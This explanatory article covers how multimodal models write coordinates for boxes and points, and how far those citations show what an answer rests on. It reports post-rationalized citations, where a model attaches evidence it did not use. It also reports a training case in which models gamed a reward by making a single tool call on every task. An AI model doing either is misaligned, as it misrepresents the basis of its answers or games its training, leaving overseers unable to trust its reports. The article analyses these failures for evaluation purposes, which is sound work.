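# Bounding boxes and points as checkable evidence for the answers of multimodal models

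## What does a model claim when it cites a box or a point?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, such as photographs or scanned pages, along with text. Some of these models can answer a question about an image with coordinates as well as words, using four numbers for a rectangle on the image or two for a point. Researchers call it grounding when a model links a word, a phrase or an answer to a region of the image in this way. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, value grounding partly for transparency, since the coordinates show the reader where to look.

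How useful a box or point is as evidence depends on what its coordinates show about the answer. The way a picture gets into a language model helps explain why anyone would want these coordinates.

### From picture to visual tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture contains no such tokens, so developers add two components that process it before the language model does. The image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each patch. The adapter (also called a "connector", "projector" or "merger") then converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question.

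The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from Alibaba's model team, describes a current adapter, a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. With patches of 16 pixels, a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels would yield 3,072 patches and, after merging, 768 visual tokens, each representing a square 32 pixels across. Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, merges patches in similar blocks. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model's visual tokens run from left to right and top to bottom, with a marker at the end of each row.

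At this stage, the visual tokens are several hundred lists of numbers, none of which matches an entry in the model's vocabulary. Researchers can still partly interpret them. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares a visual token with the vectors a language model computes for words in about three million image captions, and lists the closest matches. Averaged over 15 models, the tool found a fitting description for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% and 24% for two older methods. The standard was generous, since one fitting word among the top five was enough, and a word could count if it described something elsewhere in the image or a merely related idea. On two larger off-the-shelf models, the figure dropped to between 33% and 35%. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether these readings have any bearing on what the model then does. The method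 also needs access to the model's internals, so somebody using a chatbot can't read the visual tokens this way.

Coordinates appear in the model's output, where anyone who has the image can draw the rectangle and look inside. They are readable, unlike the model's input, but they are not a translation of that input. In *Kosmos-2*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained their model to produce coordinates by next-word prediction, exactly as it produces words, and other models do much the same in their own formats.

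### Boxes, points and overlap

A bounding box is an upright rectangle defined by two opposite corners, usually the top left and bottom right, whose positions are measured from the left and top edges of the image. Because the box must be upright, it often includes much more than the object. For example, a box around a pencil lying diagonally on a table contains mostly table.

A point is a pair of coordinates that marks an object without showing its extent. Deitke and colleagues collected more than 2.3 million pointing annotations, partly because people place points much faster than they draw boxes. The points let Molmo count objects by marking them one at a time and answer some questions by "pointing to the pixels that support the answer". A point's meaning is less precise than a box's, since a point on the handle of a cup could stand for the handle, the cup or the whole tea set. Points are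 simpler to score than boxes. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), a point counts as correct if it falls anywhere within the object's outline.

A box or a point needs a target, usually given as a referring expression, a phrase that picks out one object in the image. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, give the example of "the man who is touching his head", which works in a photograph where "the man wearing blue" would be unclear. To build their dataset, they chose images with two to four objects of the same kind, highlighted one and asked a worker to describe it. A second worker read the description and clicked on the object. If the click missed, the description went back for another attempt.

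Such datasets also include an annotated box, which is treated as the true location of the object. The usual measure of how well a model's box matches it is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose the annotated box for a cup runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200), and the model's box runs from (120, 120) to (220, 220). *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) gives a method for finding the overlap, which uses the larger of the two top-left values and the smaller of the two bottom-right values in each direction. Here the overlap runs from (120, 120) to (200, 200), so its area is 80 × 80 = 6,400 square pixels. Each box has an area of 10,000, so together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600. The IoU is 6,400 / 13,600, or about 0.47.

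A box that contains the whole cup but is twice as wide and twice as tall as the annotated one has an IoU of just 0.25. Peng and colleagues count a box as correct only if its IoU exceeds 0.5, so this one fails, although anybody looking at the picture would agree that it marks the cup. IoU measures fit, so a middling score can come from a sloppy box on the right object or a box on its neighbour, which are very different faults to a reader. The annotated boxes are also open to question, because annotators disagree about where to draw them. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that in ViDoRe V3, a document dataset for which people drew boxes freely, the annotators' boxes agreed with one another at an IoU of only 0.50.

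### Location, support and dependence

Strictly speaking, a row of coordinates claims nothing. It is the reader who takes the box as evidence, and "evidence" here can mean at least three things that are easy to run together:

- **Location accuracy**: the cited region contains the object or passage that the model names.
- **Support**: the cited region contains enough to reach the answer.
- **Dependence**: the answer would change if the content of the cited region changed. Papers often call this faithfulness.

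A photograph shows a party table with a lamp in the middle, a red plastic cup to the left of the lamp, a blue one to the right, and a mirror on the wall behind. Someone asks a model, "What colour is the cup left of the lamp?" The model correctly answers "red" and adds a bounding box.

Suppose the box lands on the cup's reflection in the mirror. Location accuracy fails because the cup itself is outside the box. Support still holds because the reflection is plainly red. Dependence may hold too, if the answer rests on those pixels. A similar case appears in the dataset by Mao and colleagues, which includes a picture where the describer must tell a boy from his reflection.

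Suppose the photograph is instead printed in black and white, above a caption that mentions the red cup on the left. The model again answers "red" and draws a box around the cup. The box's location is accurate, but the region doesn't support the answer, because no one could tell from shades of grey that the cup is red. The answer probably came from the caption, though it may still depend on the region, since swapping the cup for a bottle might change it. Ma and colleagues use the term attribution hallucination for correct answers that come with the wrong region.

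The last failure can be shown with the earlier colour photograph, where the box is squarely on a visibly red cup. Suppose someone repaints the cup green in the image, changes nothing else and asks again, and the model still answers "red". Plastic party cups are so often red in photographs that a model trained on enough of them could produce the word from the party setting alone. The original answer was correct and the boxed cup supported it, but the colour inside the box made no difference to what the model wrote. This failure shows up only when the model is tested on the repainted image.

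The distinction between support and dependence is clearest in work on text, where models cite documents instead of regions. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its training and then attached a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. For images, it is useful to keep these two conditions separate because they require very different tests.

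Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, show how different the tests for support and dependence are. They studied models that zoom in on parts of an image while working towards an answer. To test support, they gave only the zoomed-in crops to another model, GPT-4o, and checked whether it could reach the correct answer. To test dependence, they replaced the crops with crops from the wrong place, and accuracy hardly fell. This result is worrying for anyone who treats the crops as the reason for the answer, but it is limited because the model still had the full image and could have used it to answer.

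Testing dependence also takes a lot of computation. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) scores text answers separately for correctness, for citing the right documents and for the influence of each document. It measures influence by removing one document at a time and generating the answer again. With ten documents per question, that means about eleven runs, so the evaluation on all 7,405 test questions left this step out. In the one question examined closely, the citations passed the audit, but one cited document had only weak influence and seven uncited documents shifted the output. This example shows that citations can differ from the documents that influenced an answer, but it gives very little evidence of how often they do.

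Researchers can also study what an answer rests on with an attribution map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the output. The model does not write this map; software computes it from the model's attention, from gradients or from the effect of changes to the input. Outsiders can only send inputs to many of the strongest models and read their outputs, so *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) treats changing the input as the more realistic method.

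### What an auditor would want

An auditor is a person or program that checks a model's answers against the image. What the auditor needs from a box depends on the job. To confirm one answer, the auditor only needs the box to be in the right place and its contents to support the answer. The documents in *CiteVQA* average about 40 pages, and a box around the relevant clause of a contract that long saves a lot of reading. The auditor can judge the answer from the clause, whether or not the model used it. But an auditor deciding whether to trust the model on the next contract needs to know whether the model used the clause. A model that just gave the usual answer for contracts of this type will get an unusual one wrong, possibly with a box that looks just as precise.

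An auditor would also want a wrong answer to come with a visibly wrong box. If the model confuses left and right at the party table, answers "blue" and boxes the cup on the right, the auditor can spot the mistake in a second. Mistakes can be harder to spot in a financial table. Asked for the 2024 revenue, a model might give the 2023 figure and box the cell that contains it. An auditor who checks only that the number in the box matches the answer will miss the error. To catch it, the auditor has to read the column heading, which lies outside the box.

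The model generates the box token by token, just as it generates the answer, and the box can be wrong when the answer is right. Some errors are obvious from the format. Peng and colleagues, for example, count a sequence as an error if it cannot be turned into a box, such as one with a missing corner. The format does not reveal when a well-formed box surrounds the wrong thing. Because a model writes from left to right, coordinates that come after the answer cannot have influenced it, though the region they mark may have. Deitke and colleagues collected 79,000 annotations to train Molmo to use points as explanations, but made that mode available only through a special tag in the prompt because they found that its performance "can be less reliable".

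## How does a language model write coordinates?

A language model can only output tokens from its vocabulary, so its developers must choose how to represent a position in an image as tokens. They can add new tokens that stand for positions or use the digits the model already has. Researchers tried both in 2023, and the designs of late 2026 still differ.

### Kosmos-2 and its 1,024 location tokens

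Kosmos-2, which Microsoft released in June 2023, writes coordinates with new tokens. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 32 by 32 squares, called bins. Each of the 1,024 bins has its own location token. To mark a box, the model writes the tokens for the bins that contain its top-left and bottom-right corners.

Peng and colleagues modelled the format on hyperlinks in Markdown, a simple notation for web text in which the clickable words come first and the address follows. Kosmos-2 writes a phrase such as "a snowman" where the clickable words would go and the two location tokens where the address would go, which ties each box to particular words. In a caption about a snowman warming himself by a fire, for example, the snowman and the fire each have their own pair of tokens.

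The snowman's tokens are numbers 44 and 863. To turn them into a box, one has to know whether the numbering starts at zero or one, and whether it runs along the rows or down the columns. Hugging Face's *processing_kosmos2.py* (2023) contains the conversion, in a function marked as copied from Microsoft's own code. The numbering starts at zero in the top-left corner and runs along each row, so dividing a token's number by 32 gives the row, and the remainder gives the column:

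- 44 = 1 × 32 + 12, which is row 1, column 12.
- 863 = 26 × 32 + 31, which is row 26, column 31.

Each bin is 224 / 32 = 7 pixels wide, and the software places a corner at the centre of its bin. The top-left corner is therefore at (12.5 × 7, 1.5 × 7) = (87.5, 10.5), and the bottom-right corner is at (31.5 × 7, 26.5 × 7) = (220.5, 185.5). As fractions of the image, these are 0.390625, 0.046875, 0.984375 and 0.828125. The model's official documentation gives exactly these values for the snowman.

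The true corner can lie anywhere in its bin, so the centre can be off by up to 3.5 pixels in each direction. This hardly matters for the snowman, whose box is 133 pixels wide and 175 tall. Even if all four sides are off by the full 3.5 pixels, the IoU is still about 0.91. The error matters much more for small objects. Suppose a cup fills a square of two bins by two, or 14 by 14 pixels, and the model picks the correct bins. The software then draws the box from centre to centre, which makes it 7 by 7 pixels, and the IoU is 49 / 196 = 0.25. The box counts as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5, although the model chose the best tokens available. Such a cup is not especially small, since it would be 120 pixels across in a photograph 1,920 pixels wide.

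The software normally draws a box from the centre of one corner's bin to the centre of the other's. If both corners fall in the same row or column of bins, that box would have no area, so the software extends it to the bins' outer edges. As a result, a box covering one bin and a box covering two by two bins both come out at 7 by 7 pixels.

The grid is too coarse for documents. An A4 page is 297 mm tall, so each bin covers about 9 mm, or roughly two lines of ordinary print. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Issue with KOSMOS-2 encoding and decoding*, someone told a user who had tried the model on a document that the bins work well for common images but documents need more precise locations.

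The bins are also unrelated to the visual tokens. Kosmos-2's image encoder divides the image into patches 14 pixels wide, each as large as four bins, and the language model receives the whole image as just 64 visual tokens. The location tokens refer to squares on a grid that the developers laid over the picture, not to pieces of the model's input, even though the software calls them "patch index" tokens.

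### Coordinates in ordinary digits

The model in *Shikra* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes each coordinate as a decimal between 0 and 1, a fraction of the image's width or height, with nothing added to its vocabulary. A box takes four of these decimals in square brackets, and a point at the centre of a region takes two. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes 0.268 and 0.372 after the word "jacket". In a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 800 tall, that point is 268 pixels from the left and about 298 from the top.

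Chen and colleagues trained two small versions of Shikra on the same data, one with location tokens and one with numerals. The version with numerals scored higher on all eight test sets, by between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points. However, numerals make the output longer: Kosmos-2 uses two tokens for a box, while Shikra uses twelve decimal digits plus zeros, points and commas.

Shikra's coordinates have three decimals, but the last digit doesn't indicate accuracy because it is finer than the resolution of the image the model receives. The encoder divides that image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The image is therefore 224 pixels wide, and a thousandth of its width is less than a quarter of a pixel.

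Ferret, a model from Columbia University and Apple, treats regions in the prompt differently from regions in the answer. A user can mark part of an image with a point, a box, a scribble or an outline. The model accepts free-form shapes because two objects can have almost the same bounding box (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Ferret*). To turn the marked region into a vector, the model picks 512 random points inside it and takes the encoder's features at each one. In each of two rounds, it then keeps a quarter of the points and merges each one's features with those of its 24 nearest neighbours. It combines the features of the remaining 32 points into a single vector, which goes into the prompt after the region's name and coordinates.

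Ferret writes its own answers without this machinery, putting four whole numbers, each from 0 to 999, straight after the noun they belong to. Even if a user traces an object's exact outline, Ferret can only reply with an upright rectangle. *Ferret-v2* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2024) gave the model sharper images and a training stage in which it lists the boxes of all the objects in a picture, but left the output format unchanged.

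*Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also used digits, on a scale from 0 to just under 1,000. It added four special tokens, only to mark boundaries. Two mark the start and end of the coordinates, and two mark the start and end of the words that the box belongs to. Software can use these markers to find the box in the text.

### The same numbers on different scales

Qwen2.5-VL switched to writing positions in pixels. Qwen3-VL went back to a scale of 0 to 1,000, because that scale works better for images of different sizes and shapes.

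Coordinates alone don't show which scale applies. Suppose Qwen3-VL returns 300, 200, 600, 400 for a photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. On the model's scale of 0 to 1,000, the box runs from (576, 216) to (1152, 432). Someone who reads the numbers as pixels will draw it from (300, 200) to (600, 400). The two boxes have an IoU of about 0.02, so a perfect answer would look like a box around the wrong object.

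Asking for a particular format doesn't reliably help. *FindIt* (2026) tested six open models and three commercial ones, since superseded, with seven ways of writing a box. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses objects or draws boxes that match nothing. When the prompt asked for the centre, width and height, the open models scored close to zero. Reading the same numbers as two corners brought the score back to between 50 and 75, so the models had mostly written corners as usual.

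Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the vertical coordinate first. In a small trial with 20 queries, it scored 76.1 when prompted for that order and 5.9 when prompted for the horizontal coordinate first. In both cases, 80% of the replies had the requested form, so checking the form alone would not have revealed the difference. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to changes of format, although its best score was well below Gemini's. Most developers don't document their formats, so the testers had to work them out by trial and error.

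A model's coordinate format can change partway through a conversation. Voxel51, a software company, asked Qwen3.8-Max twice to find the same logo in the same image, changing only the verb. The model switched from the 0 to 1,000 scale to fractions between 0 and 1, and its output didn't flag the change. This is a single case from a hands-on trial, but it shows that software that assumes one scale throughout could misread the coordinates.

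An auditor has to find out which coordinate format the model uses before calling any box wrong. A good check is to ask the model to locate an object whose position is known and which is well away from the diagonal running from the top left to the bottom right of the image. Swapped axes would be hard to notice with an object on that diagonal, because its box would barely move.

### Points, and the designs of 2026

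Molmo writes points as text. Its successor, Molmo2, spends eight tokens on each one, six for digits and two for spaces. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, replaced the digits with three special tokens that select a place in the image:

1. The first token selects a visual token. The model computes a query vector of 512 numbers from its internal state, and a key vector of the same length for every visual token. Each visual token's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by √512, and the highest score wins. The winner covers 28 by 28 pixels.
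2. The second token selects one of the four 14-pixel patches that the adapter merged into that visual token.
3. The third token selects one of nine cells in that patch, each 14 / 3 ≈ 4.7 pixels across.

Software then converts the cell's location into ordinary coordinates. The precision is the same for images of any size, but it is finer than that of a 1,000-step scale only on images more than about 4,700 pixels wide. The greater benefit is that the model no longer has to learn a coordinate system. If a visual token already represents a cup, the model only needs a query that matches it. Clark and colleagues found that the model learned to point from fewer examples. However, once it had begun a new point, it had to select something even if nothing matched, and it sometimes produced far too many points. The researchers therefore added a "no more points" option that competes with the visual tokens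 for the highest score.

Two models from September 2026 went back to location tokens, this time finer than Kosmos-2's. In *GroundingPI* (2026) and *GroundAnything* (2026), each coordinate is a single token, numbered from 0 to 999, so a box takes four tokens and a point takes two. Their training data used a scale from 0 to 1,000, which has 1,001 values for 1,000 tokens. The rule ⌊(999v + 500) / 1000⌋ converts each value v to a token number and gives 500 and 501 the same token, an error of at most a thousandth of the image's width or height. Both models write "None" if the object is absent.

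*Hi-Token* (2026) explains why developers keep switching between ordinary digits and location tokens. With ordinary digits, a "5" can be the hundreds digit of a horizontal coordinate or the last digit of a vertical one, and the model has to infer which from context. Using 1,000 location tokens removes this ambiguity, but each token appears less often in the training data. Hi-Token is a compromise that has a separate set of ten digit tokens for each of three digit positions on each axis, which makes 60 tokens in all, and uses twelve tokens to write a box.

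*PhysMoE* (November 2026) puts both coordinates of a point into a single token instead of using bins. The image encoder already has a grid of position vectors, for example 48 by 48. The model finds the point on this grid, blends the vectors around it and converts the result into a vector the language model can use. The coordinates therefore share the image's frame of reference.

The table lists the main formats, with the smallest step that each can express across a photograph 1,920 pixels wide.

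| Model | What it writes | Scale | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | Two location tokens per box | 32 × 32 bins | 60 pixels |
| Shikra | Digits, for boxes or points | 0 to 1, three decimals | 1.9 pixels |
| Ferret | Digits, for boxes | 0 to 999 | 1.9 pixels |
| Qwen-VL | Digits between special tokens | 0 to just under 1,000 | 1.9 pixels |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Digits, for boxes or points | Pixels | 1 pixel |
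| Qwen3-VL | Digits, for boxes or points | 0 to 1,000 | 1.9 pixels |
| MolmoPoint | Three selecting tokens per point | Cells within patches | 4.7 pixels, if the image is not resized |
| GroundingPI, GroundAnything | One token per coordinate | 0 to 999 | 1.9 pixels |

### Where the training boxes come from

Besides a format for writing positions, the model must learn which positions go with which words, and captions alone may not teach it that. Chen and colleagues divided 2,400 images into quarters and asked LLaVA-13B, an early multimodal model that could not write coordinates, which quarter contained a named object. It was right 25.96% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

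Developers need far more training text with boxes in it than people could annotate by hand. For Kosmos-2, Peng and colleagues had software produce the boxes. They took images and captions from the web, extracted phrases from the captions, and used a separate detector, GLIP, to find each phrase in its image. They kept only the boxes for which GLIP's confidence was above 0.65, which left 137 million. The threshold removes boxes that GLIP was unsure about, but its confident mistakes stay in the data, and Kosmos-2 learns from them as if they were correct.

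The Kosmos-2 dataset is called GrIT, for grounded image-text pairs. The name has caused some confusion because three unrelated resources share it. Ferret's training set is also called GRIT, short for Ground-and-Refer Instruction-Tuning, and contains about 1.1 million samples, mostly converted from existing datasets. The third is a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues published in 2022. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen-VL on a version of the Kosmos-2 dataset and tested it on the benchmark, so both appear in their paper under the same name.

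Some of the training text shows a model citing boxes as it explains its answer to a question. The origin of this text makes it doubtful that it teaches a model to give evidence. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 5,922 such questions and answers for Shikra. GPT-4 could not see the images, so it worked from five captions per image and the coordinates of the objects the captions mention. The boxes in its answers therefore mark objects that fit the explanation and cannot record what anyone looked at. Ferret's data includes 34,000 conversations that You and colleagues produced with the help of ChatGPT and GPT-4, as well as examples about objects that are absent from the image.

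Qwen3-VL continued the practice of learning from other models' boxes. The Qwen team combined public datasets with new boxes generated automatically. The older Qwen2.5-VL proposed objects in unlabelled images, then located them together with a detector called Grounding DINO. A quality check removed boxes that looked inaccurate or had low confidence. For points, the team used the human annotations collected for Molmo, points derived from other datasets, and synthetic points.

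### What the training rewards

During most of this training, the model reads an image and the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for that step is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. The model learns to write coordinates the same way it learns to write other text, so writing 44 after "a snowman" is the same kind of task as writing "fire" after "warming himself by a".

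The loss therefore does not measure distance. If the correct token is 44, the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on the neighbouring bin 45 or on a bin at the far end of the picture. Coordinates written as digits have a similar problem, because 499 differs from its neighbour 500 in every digit, while 900 differs from 500 in only one. *IoU-PD* (2026) addresses this when one model learns from another, by giving the hundreds digit more weight than the tens digit and the tens digit more than the ones.

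A more serious limitation for using boxes as evidence is that the correct box exists before the model answers. GLIP drew the snowman's box independently of how Kosmos-2 would arrive at the word "snowman". The model learns from such data where a thing with a given name usually is.

One model might read the colour of the party cup from the image, while another guesses "red" and then finds the cup only to write the box. If both assign the same probabilities to the words and coordinates in the training text, they have the same loss. The training objective therefore does not favour a model that cites the region its answer relied on over one that cites a region it did not use.

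MolmoPoint uses selecting tokens to pick directly among the visual tokens. It is trained to pick the visual token that contains the annotated point, whatever the rest of the answer was based on, so its choice doesn't necessarily show which part of the image the answer came from.

The boxes may still be connected to the answers. A model that has to find the cup may well read its colour from the same visual tokens, since this would often be the easiest way to get both the box and the colour right. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Shikra to write points in its reasoning before the answer, so the points can influence the answer. But such a link would be a by-product of the training, and only experiments can show whether a particular model has it.

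Recent models are trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. Qwen3-VL's reinforcement learning includes grounding tasks whose solutions can be checked by a fixed rule. This training can reward a box for being in the right place, which next-token training does only indirectly, but the rule checks only the box's location, not whether the answer depends on the box.

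Qwen came closer to rewarding the use of evidence when it trained Qwen3-VL to call tools on an image while reasoning. It gave one reward for a correct final answer and another when a second model judged that Qwen3-VL had interpreted the tools' results correctly and reasoned coherently from them. In early experiments, models learned to make a single tool call, however hard the task, because that was enough to earn both rewards. Qwen then added a third reward, which compares the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needs. This encourages more calls on hard tasks, but it does not test whether different tool results would have changed the answer.

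## How often do the coordinates land on the right object?

Researchers usually measure location accuracy with a test called referring expression comprehension. The model receives an image and a phrase describing an object in it, then writes a box for that object. The box counts as correct if its IoU (intersection over union) with the annotated box is at least 0.5. When Kosmos-2 wrote several boxes for one phrase, Peng and colleagues scored only the first.

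The test is easier than citing evidence for an answer, because the tester supplies the phrase and the object is always in the picture. A model that answers a question has to decide what to box, and it may name something that isn't there. The test also doesn't measure whether an answer given with the box is right.

### RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg

Most published scores come from three datasets of everyday photographs. The expressions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ were collected through a two-player game in which one player described an object and the other had to find it. Each dataset has about 142,000 expressions for some 50,000 objects, with an average length of under four words. In RefCOCO+, players could not use phrases about position, such as "on the left", so they had to describe what the object looked like. RefCOCOg, the dataset by Mao and colleagues, has 85,000 expressions that average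 more than eight words and can mention position. For the party table, a typical RefCOCO phrase would be "left cup", a RefCOCO+ phrase "red cup", and a RefCOCOg phrase "the red plastic cup to the left of the lamp".

In 2023, Kosmos-2 boxed the right object for 47% to 57% of the expressions in RefCOCO, 42% to 51% in RefCOCO+ and 61% to 62% in RefCOCOg, depending on the part of each dataset. It had not trained on any of the three. Specialised models that had trained on them did much better, and one of them, FIBER, scored between 79% and 93%. Kosmos-2 may have done best on RefCOCOg because its longer descriptions are closer to the web captions the model learned from than short guessing-game phrases such as "left cup" are.

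Qwen reports an average of 92.1% across the three datasets for the largest Qwen3-VL when it reasons before answering, and 91.9% when it doesn't. In the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.6% and GPT-5 scores 66.8%, though both have since been superseded. Part of the rise since Kosmos-2 comes from Qwen including data from all three datasets in Qwen3-VL's training. Scores are also nearing the test's maximum. Even the smallest Qwen3-VL, with less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest, scores 85.6%.

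### BOP-Refer, a harder test

*BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better picture of current models. It tested 17 of them on 1,400 images of household items, toys, tools and industrial parts, mostly hand-sized and within a metre of the camera. Each image comes with one phrase. Most phrases refer to a single object, such as "the biggest mug", but 247 refer to several. The models were much worse at placing the objects in three dimensions, mainly because they misjudged distance.

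Software computed the annotated boxes. The images come from nine datasets that record the exact shape, position and orientation of each object, so the software could project a 3D model of the object onto the image and take the tightest upright rectangle around the projection. This rectangle includes any part of the object hidden behind something else.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 21,190 candidate phrases. Claude Opus 4.7 checked each one against 14 criteria and passed 62%. Then 25 people inspected the remaining phrases, image by image. They accepted at least one phrase as written for 81% of the images, rewrote a phrase for 11% and discarded the other 8%. Both models that wrote phrases were also tested, but this doesn't seem to have helped them much, since GPT-5.4 came third from last on boxes.

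Hodan and colleagues score the boxes by average precision (AP), which can be lower than accuracy for the same boxes. Suppose a model returns one box for each of 100 phrases, each phrase has one target, and 90 boxes are correct. Its precision is 0.9, and it has found 90% of the targets. AP averages the precision over all the targets, counting zero for those the model missed, so the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81 as a percentage. An AP of 81 therefore corresponds to about 90% accuracy as RefCOCO defines it. The main score averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and over the nine datasets.

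| Model | Weights | Main score | AP at IoU 0.50 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 72.6 | 91.8 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 69.1 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 69.0 | 91.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 65.8 | 85.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 65.5 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Closed | 63.1 | 83.8 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 61.9 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
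| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 61.0 | 79.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Open | 56.9 | 76.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | Open | 45.6 | 72.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | Open | 44.5 | 65.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 4 | Open | 43.7 | 65.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 25.2 | 54.9 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 18.8 | 49.0 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 4.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 3.8 | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 1.3 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

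Claude's score rose from 1.3 to 69.0 in three versions, and GPT's from 4.6 to 65.5. Hodan and colleagues take this to mean that developers used to pay little attention to boxes and now pay more. Until recently, then, an auditor could learn little about the accuracy of a model's boxes from its general ability, and last year's results are of little use for judging this year's version.

On BOP-Refer, Qwen3-VL's AP of 65.4 at the 0.50 threshold corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 80%, compared with 92% on the RefCOCO datasets. BOP-Refer's objects are less familiar and Qwen3-VL was not trained on its phrases, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's accuracy on new material.

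The best models lose much of their score because their boxes don't fit tightly enough. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score is 27.4 points short of perfect, but at the 0.50 threshold it is only 8.2 points short. The other 19.2 points come from the stricter thresholds, where the same boxes fail for being slightly off. If a box around an object 100 pixels square is too big by the same margin on every side, it can overshoot by about 20 pixels a side and still reach an IoU of 0.50. The limit is under 8 pixels at 0.75 and just over one pixel at 0.95. An auditor doesn't need a box that is accurate to one pixel, so the 0.50 column is more useful here.

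Models also lose some points because the annotated boxes include the hidden parts of objects, but only the prompts for GPT and Claude asked for this. If something hides the bottom third of a cup, a perfect box around the visible part has an IoU of 2/3 with the annotated box, which passes at a threshold of 0.50 but fails at 0.75. The missing instruction is unlikely to be the main reason Gemini 4 Carbon scored 21.0 points lower on objects that were a quarter to a half hidden than on those mostly in view, because Claude Opus 5.5 lost 20.8 points even with the instruction.

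Coordinate scales were a problem here too. The Claude API shrinks large images before Opus 4.6 receives them, and the model's coordinates refer to the smaller copy. Without correction, every coordinate for a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel photograph would be about a quarter too low, making a perfect box too small and shifting it towards the top left corner. Hodan and colleagues converted the boxes back to the original size, so scaling does not explain Opus 4.6's score of 1.3.

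Hodan and colleagues counted the targets that none of a model's boxes touched. Among the best models, the share was 1.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are only a rough guide to how often a model boxes the wrong object, because they include cases where the model returned no box and leave out cases where a box around a neighbouring object overlaps part of the target.

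The scores also make a model look better than it should when it hedges by returning several boxes for one object. GPT-6 Astra did this for 10.2% of the phrases that describe a single object, compared with 0.9% for each of the other two models. For "the rightmost T-shaped bracket", it returned five boxes. AP mostly doesn't penalize the extra boxes, because the scoring ranks the first box in each answer above the rest and GPT-6 Astra usually puts its best box first. But a reader checking the answer can't tell from five boxes which one marks the bracket.

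### A box that is slightly off

Qwen3.5 has one of the lowest scores in the table, far below both its predecessor Qwen3-VL and its successor Qwen3.6. Hodan and colleagues found that its boxes sat too far to the right by about 4% of the image width on all nine datasets. The two other Qwen models used the same prompt and conversion software but didn't show the shift, and the researchers found no cause in their own code.

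The effect of such a shift depends on the object's width. Suppose the predicted box has the right size and vertical position but is shifted sideways by *s*, and the object is *w* wide. The predicted and correct boxes share a strip of width *w* − *s* and together cover a width of *w* + *s*. Both have the same height, so the IoU is (*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*). If the shift is 4% of the image width, the box for an object that spans 10% of the width has an IoU of 6/14, or 0.43, and fails. For an object that spans 20%, the IoU is 16/24, or 0.67, and the box passes.

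| Width of object (% of image) | IoU after a 4% shift | Passes at 0.5? | Centre of box still within the annotated box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.20 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.43 | No | Yes |
| 12 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |

The box passes the standard test if the object is at least three times as wide as the shift, or 12% of the image's width. Its centre stays within the annotated box if the object is more than twice as wide as the shift, or 8%. Between these two widths, the box fails the test although its centre is still on the object. On the party table, for example, such a box might cover the right-hand 60% of the red cup and a strip of bare tablecloth, and a viewer would conclude that the model meant that cup.

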